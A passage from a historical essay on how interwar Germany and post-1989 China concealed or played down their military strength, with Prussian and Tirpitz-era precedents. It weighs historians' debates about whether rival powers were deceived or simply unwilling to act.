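Even the work in Russia survived the exposure. After a pause, and further revelations in early 1928, the German and Soviet armies expanded their cooperation with the approval of Stalin and of Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Their cooperation peaked in 1931.

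Foreign governments had learned about factories and arms shipments but still knew little about the training bases. By Junge's account, the British ambassador in Berlin first reported in 1932 that the two armies had close technical contact, and the French knew of Lipetsk only by the end of 1933, after the Germans had left. But Cecil Melville's book on the two armies' relations, *The Russian Face of Germany*, had come out in 1932 and was on sale in London.

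### Rearming under Hitler, 1933–1935

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and ended the cooperation with the Red Army that summer. He disliked dealing with the Soviet Union, and he felt strong enough to train pilots and test weapons at home. He told his cabinet that rearmament came before everything else, and within two years the army had tripled.

His government still disguised the build-up. Krupp passed off its mass production of tanks as tractor production, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg (October 1, 1935)*. In 1932 the defence ministry had classified its list of officers, which would have revealed that there were more than the treaty allowed. In 1933 the government also invented an air raid to show that Germany was defenceless. It announced that foreign bombers, which it hinted were Soviet, had dropped leaflets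 on Berlin.

Rearmament on this scale was too expensive to hide in inflated budget requests. Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the central bank, arranged for four large companies to found a shell company called the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo, with only one million marks in capital. Arms makers drew bills on Mefo for the orders they delivered instead of invoicing the government. Mefo promised to pay the bills, and the state guaranteed that promise. An arms maker could keep a bill and earn interest, or turn it into cash through the banks, because the central bank had agreed to accept the bills. The bills formally fell due after three months, but the government could extend them for up to five years.

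Mefo bills came to about 12 billion marks by 1938, and none of that debt appeared in the published budget. The central bank listed the bills among ordinary commercial paper. The bills let the government borrow without alarming lenders at home and hid from foreigners how much it was spending on arms. The ordinary accounts were misleading too. For 1936 the published "white" budget showed about 340 million marks, while a secret "black" budget exceeded three billion.

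The hidden finance probably deceived even people who were sure Germany was arming. Purves (1966), in *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939*, found that many British observers expected economic trouble to limit the build-up. In April 1935 the *Manchester Guardian*'s correspondent reported that rearmament was slowing because Germany could not pay for it.

At the start of 1933, the British Air Ministry estimated that Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use. A Foreign Office memorandum of February 1934 put the number at 338, including 62 still under construction. The Air Ministry had a low opinion of the planes, but it expected German aircraft to match the latest British models soon.

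German officials barely kept the secret. In June 1933 one named Bolle told the British air attaché that trying to conceal the air programme was useless. He took this back when London protested, but the attaché believed the German government had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react to open rearmament. Another time, when the attaché pointed out two new express mail planes to the wife of a German aviation official, she said she supposed they were the new single-seat fighters.

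From June 1934 the British Foreign Office and Air Ministry openly disagreed about German air strength, partly because they relied on different sources. Sir Robert Vansittart, the permanent head of the Foreign Office, had an informant in the German air ministry who gave him its budget and details of construction. He and a colleague, Ralph Wigram, passed information to newspapers and to Winston Churchill, who was then out of office.

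Public estimates were higher still. The Air Ministry thought that Germany could use about 250 of its commercial aircraft for military operations. In March 1934 one member of parliament said that Germany could convert 1,099 at once, and in July the same member put the number at 1,800. Newspapers owned by Lord Rothermere printed a figure of about 2,400. Much of the British public was thus already exaggerating German air power while the German government was still trying to hide it.

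### From concealment to bluff

Early in March 1935 Hitler was due to receive British ministers in Berlin. The British government published a white paper that criticised Germany's rearmament, and Hitler put the visit off, claiming to have a cold. On 9 March Hermann Göring revealed that Germany had an air force, and on 16 March Hitler announced conscription. When Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, and Anthony Eden came to Berlin later that month, Hitler told them that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. (Gordon writes that the meeting never took place, but Hitler had only postponed it.)

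The claim was false, and it reversed the earlier deception. Until then Germany had wanted its rivals to think they had little to worry about. It could no longer hope for that after disclosing the air force, and it still needed years to build the forces Hitler wanted. If Britain and France had known how weak the new air force was, they might have used force while it was still safe. In terms of the response chain, Germany stopped trying to prevent its rivals from noticing and believing, and tried to influence what they decided.

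The air force put on mass flights for German crowds and foreign visitors. It repainted Junkers transports to look like newly built bombers and flew them alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. At air shows it displayed a Dornier bomber that could outrun several foreign fighters. That aircraft was hand-built, and the production models had smaller engines and were much slower. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured factories and flew German planes, and told Allied officials that Britain and France would be foolish to take military action. Gordon reports that Neville Chamberlain, by then prime minister, took this assessment to the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

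The bluff worked well because many politicians and commentators in Britain already feared air attack. They believed that nothing could stop a bomber and that bombing could decide a war within days. In March 1934 Clement Attlee, a leading Labour politician, told parliament that air forces could destroy whole cities fairly easily. British leaders said such things in public so often that, in Gordon's view, they showed the German government where they were easiest to deceive.

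Bluffing also worked against Germany by encouraging Britain to rearm. Vansittart leaked the parity claim to the press without the government's permission, which helped supporters of rearmament. In May 1935 the British government announced that it would expand the air force at home to about 1,500 front-line aircraft by 1937, partly to counter planes that Germany did not yet have.

Hitler's government went on hiding some things while it exaggerated others. It presented the Heinkel 111 as an airliner with a smoking lounge, which became the bomb bay in the military version. It sent airmen to the Spanish Civil War as "volunteers" with false papers and Spanish uniforms.

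At sea, Germany understated the size of its ships. Under the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Britain allowed Germany to build a fleet, including submarines, of up to 35 percent of British tonnage. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* and its sister ship *Tirpitz* at 35,000 tons each, which was the international limit. *Bismarck* displaced about 41,700 tons by the treaty measure, nearly a fifth more. False tonnage is hard to detect because a foreign observer can see a ship's guns and length but not its armour or full weight.

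The extra tonnage was small compared with what Britain had openly conceded. The Versailles treaty had forbidden Germany to build submarines or any warship over 10,000 tons, and Britain set both limits aside without consulting France. *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935* (Hall, 2009) describes an unsettled debate over why, with some historians seeing the start of appeasement and others an attempt to win Hitler's favour. In 1938, when Germany had been building *Bismarck* for almost two years, the British still trusted the agreement enough to withhold basic technical information about the German navy from the French, because they thought sharing it would break faith with Germany.

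### Were the Allies deceived or unwilling?

Historians disagree about how well informed the British were. Purves concluded that the government and the public knew most of what mattered about German rearmament, and that official estimates, especially of the air force, were usually more accurate than those of the press or individual members of parliament. He relied on published documents, memoirs, debates and newspapers because the government had not yet opened its records. Wark (2010), who drew on the archives for *The Ultimate Enemy*, first published in 1985, found many misperceptions and argues that faulty intelligence was crucial in shaping appeasement.

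Both can be right, because they emphasise different things. Officials in 1934 had a fair idea of how many warplanes Germany had. They were much less sure how fast it could build more, how good its designs were and how Hitler meant to use the planes. Johnson argues that Western leaders badly underestimated the technical quality of German weapons in the crises of the late 1930s, while Gordon argues that they overestimated the strength of the air force in the same years. They could easily have made both mistakes, since they could know little about Germany's laboratories and still overcount its bombers.

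The evidence that Germany deceived its rivals before 1935 is weak. The Allies had the commission's report and the revelations of 1926, and the British had good figures on German aircraft from 1933 on. Johnson finds that the British and French governments were broadly aware of the pace of German rearmament under Hitler. But France cut its army by 10 percent in 1933 and began serious defence measures only in 1936. In Britain, Chamberlain, as chancellor of the exchequer, reduced a defence budget that was already low. British planners had assumed for years that no major war would come for at least a decade. Voters in both countries wanted disarmament, and neither government had money to spare in the Depression.

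Almost ten years passed between the exposures of December 1926 and the start of serious French rearmament. Even if the Allies could not have been certain until the Foreign Office memorandum of February 1934, France took about two more years to respond. Failure to notice can explain little of the delay.

Secrecy may still have affected what officials were willing to believe. Gordon cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation that British estimates of operational German aircraft stayed low for so long because a higher estimate would have called for action that officials did not want to take. Wark likewise describes senior officials trying to fit their view of German power to existing policy. If so, incomplete information gave reluctant ministers an excuse, and better German secrecy would have made little difference to them. This is hard to prove, because officials who adjust an estimate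 to suit policy rarely write down why.

Secrecy probably mattered more in the early 1920s than at any later time. France had shown in the Ruhr that it would send troops into Germany, and German officers feared that the Allies would use treaty violations as a reason to occupy the whole country. In 1919 Seeckt's first envoy to Moscow, the former Turkish war minister Enver Pasha, was carrying sensitive German military papers when he crashed in Lithuania, where the authorities detained him. A young German officer got him out of jail before the Allies could obtain the papers. If they had obtained them, military cooperation with Moscow might never have started.

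Deception mattered again after 1935, when Germany wanted to look strong. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region that the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep free of soldiers. The French chief of staff told his government that the army might be able to respond in about a year if it got enough money. He urged a peaceful solution, saying Germany already had the strongest army in Europe. Johnson traces France's weakness largely to a decade of secret German work. But France's own choices also contributed to it, and the general may have exaggerated German strength because he did not want to fight.

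By the time of Munich, British and French leaders believed that Germany was ahead and that they needed to buy time. Germany had been arming quickly, so they had reason to worry, but its displays made the gap look wider than it was. The governments knew that Germany was arming, but overestimating its strength made them more reluctant to resist, so "knew but would not act" is too simple a description of these years.

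### What secrecy bought

The secret programmes in the Soviet Union trained fewer than a thousand Germans, according to an account republished by the history site Brewminate. But by the same account, 22 future Luftwaffe generals of three-star rank or above had studied, taught or commanded at Lipetsk, and 17 students from Kama went on to command at least a division in the war. Others ran training as the forces grew, when few German officers had any experience of tanks or planes.

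The tested designs saved time. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after it signed the naval agreement with Britain, which was possible only because it had spent years developing submarines abroad. Secret work was also cheap. Johnson points out that the German army kept up with its rivals at a fraction of what they spent by building a few prototypes, copying foreign equipment and using foreign partners.

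In an interview with the University of Notre Dame, where he teaches, Johnson goes further and says that without the Soviet bases Germany "wouldn't have had modern tanks or planes at all". He has a strong case on tanks, because Germany had nowhere else to test them on that scale, but he overstates the case on planes. Germany had an advanced civil aircraft industry, the Allies had allowed it to build fast aircraft since 1926, and foreign subsidiaries gave it another way around the ban. The British Air Ministry still thought German military aircraft unsatisfactory in early 1934, after eight years of work at Lipetsk. By then the bases had given Germany experienced instructors and a lot of knowledge, but not yet a superior air force.

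Germany built most of the military strength it used in 1939 after March 1935, when it was rearming openly. Between 1933 and 1939, its armed forces grew from 100,000 men to nearly four million, and from a few dozen combat vehicles to thousands of tanks and planes. They could grow so fast because Germany already had a trained core, but no government could have called up millions of men in secret. The war in Spain also gave German airmen far more combat experience than mock battles at Lipetsk could. Gordon repeats Whaley's estimate that the war produced more than 14,000 pilots with combat experience, although that number can hardly refer to pilots alone.

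By hiding its weapons work in the Soviet Union, Germany also helped to arm a future enemy. Soviet factories made 26 tanks in 1928 and 3,121 in 1932, and just before the war most Soviet tank production depended on plants that German firms had built, managed or equipped. The head of the Red Army's mechanised forces listed what his designers had taken from Kama, including a Krupp suspension, welded hulls and gun sights. According to Johnson, these borrowings influenced the T-34, the main Soviet tank after Germany invaded in 1941.

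## China after 1989: "hide your strength, bide your time"

After 1989, the whole world could see China's economy growing, so China could not hide its rise as Germany had hidden weapons between the wars. It could still play down what it meant to do with its new wealth. Many foreign analysts believe it did so on the advice of Deng Xiaoping, its most powerful leader from the late 1970s. They sum up his advice in the four-character phrase *taoguang yanghui*, which English writers usually translate as "hide your strength, bide your time".

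Deng had reason to be cautious. In June 1989 the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and Western governments imposed sanctions. Within months, communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. Early in 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in six weeks, and that December the Soviet Union dissolved. China and the United States had cooperated for two decades largely because both feared the Soviet Union, and that reason was now gone.

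### What Deng said

On 4 September 1989 Deng told senior Party leaders to observe events coolly, hold their ground, respond calmly and get on with practical work. In talks that month he also warned them that plenty of people in the world wanted to do China harm, according to an article in China Leadership Monitor. The phrase "hide your strength, bide your time" does not appear in the official text of 4 September or anywhere else in the volume of his works for 1982 to 1992, published in English as Deng (1994), *Selected Works of Deng Xiaoping*. Yamazaki (2018), *中国外交における「韜光養晦」の再検討*, established this in a study of the phrase's origin.

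Yamazaki found only one official publication in which Deng uses it, a chronicle of his life, in an entry for April 1992. Deng says there that if China works on quietly for some more years it will become a sizeable political force, and its words will carry a different weight in the world. (Yamazaki places the remark in Deng's tour of southern China, but the published talks from that tour, Deng (1992), date from 18 January to 21 February.)

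Other people had already credited Deng with the phrase by then. Two Chinese articles used it in May 1991, one attributing it to the Party leadership and the other to Deng, and the *New York Times* mentioned it that September. In November a Hong Kong magazine printed a full 24-character formula, ending with an instruction never to take the lead. A former diplomat, Chen Youwei, recalled that the Foreign Ministry had quoted a similar formula as early as its report on the events of 1989, but Yamazaki could not obtain the report to check. Deng probably used the phrase in private by 1991, though nobody has shown exactly when.

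He certainly did not coin the phrase. Yang Wenchang, a former vice foreign minister, traced its history in a newspaper article, Yang (2011), *Diplomatic words of wisdom*. A sixth-century prince, Xiao Tong, used *taoguang* to describe sages who withdrew from public life, and writers of the Song dynasty (960–1279) used *yanghui* for people who cultivated themselves to achieve something. Yang translates the two together as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". None of the four characters means "strength" or "time", so the usual English version is an interpretation. It has some support, since Yamazaki also explains the idiom as hiding one's ability and waiting for an opportunity.

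### How the phrase became a slogan

Yamazaki's main finding is that Qian Qichen, the foreign minister, added *taoguang yanghui* to his account of Deng's foreign policy between December 1994 and December 1995. Qian wrote the foreign policy entry for a dictionary of Deng's thought that a Chinese publisher brought out in December 1994, and his list of Deng's guidelines for the crisis years did not include the phrase. He included it in a December 1995 speech at a Foreign Ministry conference on Deng's ideas about diplomacy. The ministry's publishing house printed the speech in 1996, and from then on Chinese diplomats quoted the phrase regularly.

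Yamazaki (2022), in *The Rise of the Taoguang Yanghui in Chinese Diplomacy*, argues that the ministry needed the phrase to defend its policy at home. In 1995 and 1996 the army held large exercises and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, nationalism was growing, and officers wanted a harder line. The diplomats were trying to get China into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required concessions, and they had to repair relations with the United States and Japan. Their critics called them weak. Generals would find it much harder to object if the diplomats could say they were following Deng. The phrase was also vague enough to cover almost any compromise. Zheng Bijian, who had written speeches for Deng and helped edit his works, promoted it at the same conference.

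Yamazaki concedes that the evidence for this motive is circumstantial, since the Party's internal papers remain closed. The references from 1991 also show that the ministry did not invent the phrase. But the difference between Qian's two texts is hard to explain if *taoguang yanghui* had guided all of Chinese foreign policy since 1989, because the foreign minister would hardly have left its central principle out of his own summary.

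The phrase was not much of a secret after that. In 1996 it appeared on the back cover of *China Can Say No*, a nationalist bestseller, and in 2002 the Pentagon quoted it in a report on China's military power. Some versions of the phrase end with "do something worthwhile", but the American one ends with "never claim leadership", as Hsin Chih Chen, a political scientist in Taiwan, points out.

### A modest policy or a plan to delay resistance

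Yang interprets the policy as harmless. He writes that Deng wanted China's diplomats to be calm, watch how the world was changing and avoid taking the lead. In his account, Deng did not mean this as a temporary stance, and the advice applies whether a country's circumstances are good or bad. Yang complains that a senior American diplomat asked him when China would take its sword out from under the table. Wu Jianmin, another former diplomat, reported that Premier Wen Jiabao told China's ambassadors in 2004 that the policy would still apply in a hundred years.

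Yang and Wu both had reason to favor this reading. Yang was a vice minister when he promoted the phrase at a conference in 1999, and Wu spent years recommending it to the Chinese public. They may have been sincere, but a government that was only biding its time would have given foreigners the same explanation.

*The long game* (Doshi, 2021) defends the other reading, that between 1989 and 2008 China quietly set out to weaken American power over it, under the guideline of hiding capabilities and biding time. Rush Doshi, an American scholar who joined the staff of the National Security Council in 2021, compared Party documents, memoirs and officials' daily records with what China did. China bought weapons that could keep the US Navy away from its coast. It joined regional organisations partly to stop the United States from using them against it, and partly to reassure neighbours who might otherwise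 have joined an American coalition. It also worked to end the yearly vote in which Congress could have taken away its normal access to the American market.

Doshi's strongest evidence is that Party leaders made the advice conditional. By his account, they explicitly tied it to the "international balance of forces", a euphemism for China's strength relative to the United States. In April 1992, Deng likewise recommended lying low for some years, until China had more influence. Such temporary advice is hard to reconcile with Yang's claim that it suits a country in good times and bad.

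Doshi and Yamazaki disagree most directly about the phrase's official standing. Doshi treats it as a Party guideline, a type of instruction ranking just below the Party line. Yamazaki thinks it was never official policy. The phrase does not appear in reports to Party congresses, the Foreign Ministry's yearbooks, Jiang Zemin's 1997 eulogy for Deng or Hu Jintao's 2004 speech on the centenary of Deng's birth. Jiang and Hu, Deng's successors, used it mainly when speaking to diplomats.

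The phrase's absence from public documents proves little, because a government that wanted to hide its ambition would also have left it out. Yamazaki supports Doshi's case by recording that Hu used the phrase in August 2006, at a conference on foreign affairs attended by every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. An internal document recorded his words, but the official news agency cut them from its report, and they did not appear in Hu's collected works until 2016. Yamazaki suggests they may have been cut because the phrase alarmed foreigners or because it annoyed Chinese nationalists, who thought it timid. If the leadership was mainly worried about foreigners, it was concealing the policy of hiding strength itself, whereas a greater worry about nationalists would mean it was protecting itself at home.

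Some of China's behaviour is hard to reconcile with Doshi's account. A government that put avoiding American resistance above everything else would not have fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 or occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claimed. In *China: Actions Belie Rhetoric*, Paal (2010), a former American representative in Taiwan, points out that China took the reef shortly after the US Navy had left its Philippine base at Subic Bay. He sees a pattern, since China had also taken islands in 1974, as American power in the region receded, and in 1988, as Soviet power did. That suggests opportunism at least as much as patience. Yamazaki's description of soldiers and diplomats pursuing different aims is also hard to square with Doshi's view that the Party coordinates all its instruments.

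Reading long-term plans into Deng's sayings is risky. In 1992 he remarked that the Middle East had oil and China had rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After China restricted rare earth exports, many commentators took the remark as proof of a decades-old plan. The geographer Julie Klinger told the magazine Domino Theory that she had read Chinese newspapers and policy documents from the early 1990s and found that people understood the remark differently at the time. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and Chinese writers were warning that valuable resources attract foreign intervention.

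A combination of the two accounts seems most likely. Deng gave cautious advice in a dangerous period and expected China to need it for some years. The Foreign Ministry later turned it into a slogan for its own purposes, and leaders found it useful to repeat while the United States was far stronger. If so, Chinese leaders thought about how their country's growth looked to others and held some things back as a result, but they need not have had a plan in 1989 to displace the United States.

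### What China hid and what it could not

China did not hide its economic growth. On his 1992 tour, Deng said publicly that the new industrial zones in the south had grown faster than he had expected. Trade would have been hard to hide, because importing countries recorded China's exports in their own statistics and foreign firms owned or supplied many of the factories.

Military spending was easier to obscure. The government published a defence budget every year, but it left out items that other countries usually count, such as some weapons bought from Russia and part of the cost of research. In 2002 the published figure was about $20 billion, while the Pentagon thought the true total could be as high as $65 billion. Independent institutes' estimates were usually lower than the Pentagon's but still well above the official figure. Even the official budget showed that spending was growing,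 by more than ten percent in almost every year of the 1990s and 2000s, and American officials who distrusted the figure tended to assume the worst.

The best-known case of plain deception is the purchase of the *Varyag*, an unfinished aircraft carrier without weapons or electronics that Ukraine inherited when the Soviet Union broke up. Xu Zengping, a Hong Kong businessman who had once played basketball for a Chinese army team, bought the hull for $20 million in 1998 through a company registered in Macau. The company said it would turn the ship into a floating hotel and casino. Turkey kept the hull out of the Bosphorus for well over a year because it feared that a drifting carrier might block the strait. Tugs brought it to the Chinese port of Dalian in March 2002. The casino was never built, and in September 2012 the navy put the ship into service as the *Liaoning*, its first aircraft carrier.

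Xu told the *South China Morning Post* in 2015 that he had acted for the navy from the start, and that the ship's engines were still intact when he bought it. He had reason to exaggerate his role, but the casino story was implausible even at the time, because Macau's harbour was too shallow for the ship and the company had no casino licence. The story gave Ukraine and Turkey a civilian purpose to cite when they let the hull go, and allowed China to deny the purchase if the deal caused a scandal. It did little to help China surprise the United States, because the refit took place in an open dock, where foreigners could photograph the ship from the city and by satellite for years before it sailed.

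China made a more effective choice by not building carriers for two decades. Doshi argues that it put them off and invested in sea mines, submarines and the world's first anti-ship ballistic missile. These were cheap for the damage they could do, and mines can't be used to threaten distant neighbours. He says China delayed because carriers cost too much, the US Navy could easily have sunk them, and they would have unsettled the region. Only the third reason concerns appearances, and even then China was forgoing carriers rather than concealing them. Of Walt's four components of threat, China was limiting its offensive capability, or at least the most visible part of it, while its total power grew openly.

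China's leaders consistently played down their country's ambitions, saying that it would never seek hegemony and was still a developing country. In the 2000s Zheng Bijian proposed the slogan "peaceful rise". No foreign inspector could have tested such statements, and the people who made them may not have known what China would want once it was strong.

### From "actively" to open display

In September 2008 the American financial system nearly collapsed, while China's economy hardly slowed. Ten months later Hu told China's ambassadors there had been "a major change in the balance of international forces", according to *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. He then added one word to Deng's formula, saying China should persist in *taoguang yanghui* and *actively* do something worthwhile.

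Doshi thinks the added word marked the start of a second strategy, in which China began to build its own order in Asia. Yang quotes the same sentence but emphasizes its first half, as proof that nothing had changed. Scholars at the time could not tell which half would matter more. In *Lying Low No More?*, Chen and Wang (2011) expected China to keep the strategy with some modifications.

They were right for about two years. Xi Jinping took over the Party in November 2012, and at a conference on relations with neighbouring countries in October 2013 he introduced a new expression, *fenfa youwei*, "striving for achievement". Zhao (2015), in *The "New Normal" for China's Economy and Great Power Diplomacy*, wrote that a low profile no longer suited a country with so much influence. Poh and Li saw Xi's first term as a transition, because the government was still busy at home and had little experience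 of larger responsibilities abroad. Stevens (2025), in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command*, describes the change as finished and writes that Xi has used the wealth his three predecessors built up to extend China's influence in East Asia.

China displayed its strength more and more openly. From late 2013 it dredged sand onto reefs in the South China Sea and built runways on them. In 2017 the official news agency declared, in a commentary published in English by the Center for Strategic Translation, that China was strong enough to contribute more to mankind and that capitalism and the West could not dominate the new world order alone. Chinese diplomats began to insult foreign critics in public, a style named after the Chinese action film *Wolf Warrior*. *New Tail for China's 'Wolf Warrior' Diplomats*, a commentary by the journalist Peter Martin for the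 Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the tone to Xi's directives and public opinion.

On 3 September 2025 the army paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles through Beijing as Xi watched with the leaders of Russia and North Korea. Two months later the navy commissioned its third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*. China still does some things without announcing them, such as building fields of missile silos, but it no longer pretends to be modest. By 2026 it was also presenting itself as a "responsible great power" in contrast to an unpredictable United States. Chong Ja Ian warned in a Carnegie Endowment commentary that the more convincing this image became, the more other countries would expect of China.

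This history is stronger evidence against Yang's reading than anything in the texts, because a permanent habit of modesty should have survived China's success. It fits Doshi's reading better, but a new leader with different views would have produced much the same record. Doshi denies that Xi's personality explains the change and points out that it began under Hu. He may be right about the date, but other scholars doubt that China changed much in 2009.

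### Did China really become more assertive in 2009?

In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, Johnston (2013), a political scientist at Harvard, examined seven events of late 2009 and 2010 that commentators had presented as signs that China had become tougher. He defined assertive diplomacy as explicitly threatening another state with more serious consequences than before. By that standard, he found little new in most of the events.

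At the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, for example, Chinese diplomats refused binding limits on emissions and strict checks on their performance, as they had since the early 1990s. Other governments' reaction had changed, and the Chinese were not ready for it. A month later China protested against an American arms sale to Taiwan and broke off military contacts, as it had after a sale in 2008. It also threatened for the first time to punish the companies involved, but Johnston found no evidence that it carried out the threat. He found more assertive words and behaviour only in the disputes over islands and waters near China.

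Johnston also recalled how China had behaved while it was supposedly lying low. After American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the government let students pelt the US embassy in Beijing with rocks. The *People's Daily* printed 447 reports on the bombing that year, and 165 of them called American or NATO conduct barbaric. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and China held the American crew for more than a week until it got an apology. The *People's Daily* wrote about sovereignty more often after each of the crises between 1996 and 2005 than it did in 2010.

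Dingding Chen and Xiaoyu Pu argued in their exchange with Johnston, *Debating China's Assertiveness*, that his definition was too narrow, because a state can also assert itself without threatening anyone, by launching new institutions or taking the lead on an issue. Observers in the region had no doubt that China was becoming more aggressive. The China Story's *China's Foreign Policy Aggressiveness* called this the most puzzling feature of Chinese policy in 2010 and 2011, because China had spent the previous decade winning friends in South-East Asia.

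The maritime disputes, the exception in Johnston's findings, now look more important than the rest, because China went on to build artificial islands in the disputed waters and these disputes worried its neighbours most. But his evidence on the earlier period stands, and it weakens the idea that China had successfully concealed an aggressive side until 2009, since newspapers had reported on that side in 1996, 1999 and 2001. American opinion changed much more abruptly than Chinese behaviour did. Johnston's charts show that the number of articles about an "assertive" China rose sharply in 2010. In an essay for the Hoover Institution that year, Michael Swaine reported that some American politicians, officers and business people had begun to question whether China still wanted to cooperate with the West.

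### How late was the American response?

The United States took three main steps against China's rise. In November 2011 President Obama announced that the United States would shift its attention and some of its forces to Asia, a policy his officials called the "rebalance". In December 2017 the Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China as a rival that wanted to displace the United States in the region. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The table compares these steps with China's approximate shares of world output (World Bank data at market exchange rates) and world military spending (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates).

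| Year | American policy | China's share of world output | China's share of world military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Sanctions after Tiananmen, soon relaxed | Under 2% | 1–2% |
| 2001 | Support for China's entry into the WTO | 4% | 3–4% |
| 2011 | Rebalance to Asia | 10% | 8% |
| 2017 | Strategy naming China as a rival | 15% | 13% |
| 2022 | Controls on advanced chips | 18% | 13% |

Doshi notes that no rival or group of rivals had reached 60 percent of American output in more than a century, and that China passed this mark as early as 2014. By then the United States had taken only the first of the three steps, and only mildly. Obama sent marines to northern Australia in rotations that grew to about 2,500, and planned to base 60 percent of the navy's ships in the Pacific by 2020. Meanwhile, Congress was cutting the defence budget.

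American officials noticed China's rise long before they responded to it. The Pentagon was publishing yearly reports on Chinese military power by 2002. In its 2006 strategy review, it wrote that China had the greatest potential of any major power to compete militarily with the United States, and it moved more submarines to the Pacific. It is harder to judge what Americans believed, because they disagreed about China's intentions. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both argued that trade would make China richer, freer and easier to live with. Anyone who accepted that theory would have seen China's growth as good news, and accurate figures for it would not have alarmed them.

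Commercial interest worked in the same direction. In the 1990s American companies lobbied hard against linking trade to human rights, and in 2000 they campaigned for permanent normal trade relations, which ended the yearly vote in Congress on China's trade status. After China joined the WTO in December 2001, they moved much of their production there. Many firms would have wanted access to the Chinese market whatever the government said about China's place in the world.

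George W. Bush had called China a "strategic competitor" during his election campaign, and the collision of April 2001 seemed to confirm it. But after the attacks of 11 September, he wanted China's help against terrorism, and for the next decade the United States sent its troops and much of its money to Afghanistan and Iraq. Paal wrote in November 2010 that these commitments would still delay any shift of resources to East Asia. Obama announced the rebalance a year later, a month before the last American troops left Iraq. China's low profile did not cause these wars, which by themselves explain a large part of the delay.

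China sometimes dropped its restraint while it was still weak, and the United States did not respond by holding back its growth, so it is doubtful that secrecy was what protected that growth. In March 1996, during China's missile tests near Taiwan, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The following month he and the Japanese prime minister reaffirmed their countries' alliance. This rapid balancing did not last as a general policy, and four years later Congress voted for permanent trade relations with China. In April 2001 China held an American aircrew, but it still joined the WTO with American support that December.

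The second test is the period after 2009. If hiding its ambition had been China's main protection, the United States should have responded soon after China stopped hiding it. The first American step did come within about two years of Hu's speech, partly because of the quarrels at sea, but the chip controls took thirteen years. For most of that time, China was building islands, lending money across Asia and talking openly about the centre of the world stage, while American governments were still arguing about what to do.

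Restraint could still have tipped some close decisions. The House of Representatives approved permanent trade relations with China in May 2000 by 237 votes to 197, so the bill would have failed if twenty supporters had switched sides. It could plausibly have lost that many if Chinese leaders had spent the 1990s announcing that they meant to push the United States out of Asia. But even if the bill had failed, Congress might have kept allowing the yearly renewals of China's trade status, as it had since 1980. China would then have faced more uncertainty and perhaps less foreign investment, but not a blockade of its trade.

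China's low profile may have had more effect in Asia than in Washington. Its neighbours were less able than the United States to offset China's power and had more to fear from choosing sides. Doshi believes that China joined regional bodies partly to keep its neighbours out of an American coalition, and for most of the 2000s they stayed out. Many of them were also earning more from trade with China every year. Johnston points out that no American president since 1972 had adopted containment as national strategy, at least in any document or memoir he could find, so until 2011 China's neighbours had no anti-Chinese coalition to join.

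The American failure was therefore mostly a failure to act. Officials saw China's growth, had reasonable estimates of its weapons and could read the slogan about hiding strength in their own department's reports. Many misjudged what China would later want, but much of this was self-deception. China's leaders gave up little to encourage the mistake. They postponed a few weapons and kept their speeches modest.

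It is not clear whether the response came too late. The United States could still restrict China's access to advanced chips in 2022 because it and its allies controlled the machines for making them. But China's economy may already have grown too large for the United States to match alone. Doshi estimated that by 2021 it was 25 percent larger than the American economy, after adjusting for lower prices in China. In "Underestimating China", an article Doshi discussed in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he and Kurt Campbell, another former Biden official, argue that the United States now needs the combined scale of its allies to offset China's advantages.

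## Other attempts and how often concealment has worked

Germany's rivals knew about its rearmament, and public trade statistics showed China's growth, so neither case shows what happens when concealment succeeds. Other governments have hidden their strength more successfully, though some gained surprisingly little from it.

### Armies and fleets

The German officers who hid soldiers from the Versailles inspectors had a Prussian precedent. After defeating Prussia in 1806, Napoleon made it agree in September 1808 to limit its army to 42,000 men for ten years and have no militia. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who was reforming the army, had each company send a few trained men home every month and replace them with recruits, who got a short course of drill. This kept the army within its limit on paper while the number of trained civilians grew.

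This system had added little more than 20,000 men to Prussia's permitted strength by 1813, when Prussia turned on Napoleon. The American historian William Shanahan showed in 1945 that regular soldiers and trained reserves together came to only about 65,000 men. German writers had repeated for a century that the system produced 150,000 trained reserves.

In 1811 the French also found out that Prussia was calling up reserves disguised as labourers on its fortifications. Napoleon demanded that Prussia stop, and its king gave way. A few months later Prussia had to supply about 20,000 men for the French invasion of Russia. Prussia got free because Napoleon lost his army in Russia. It then openly introduced conscription and a militia, and by August 1813 it had more than a quarter of a million men under arms.

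Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took over the German naval office in 1897. In a secret memorandum that June, he told the Kaiser that Britain was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. He did not expect to outbuild the British, but he wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to hold off France and Russia afterwards. He planned for a "danger zone" until the fleet reached that strength, a period in which Britain could destroy it at little risk. German officers remembered that in 1807 the British had attacked Copenhagen and carried off the fleet of neutral Denmark.

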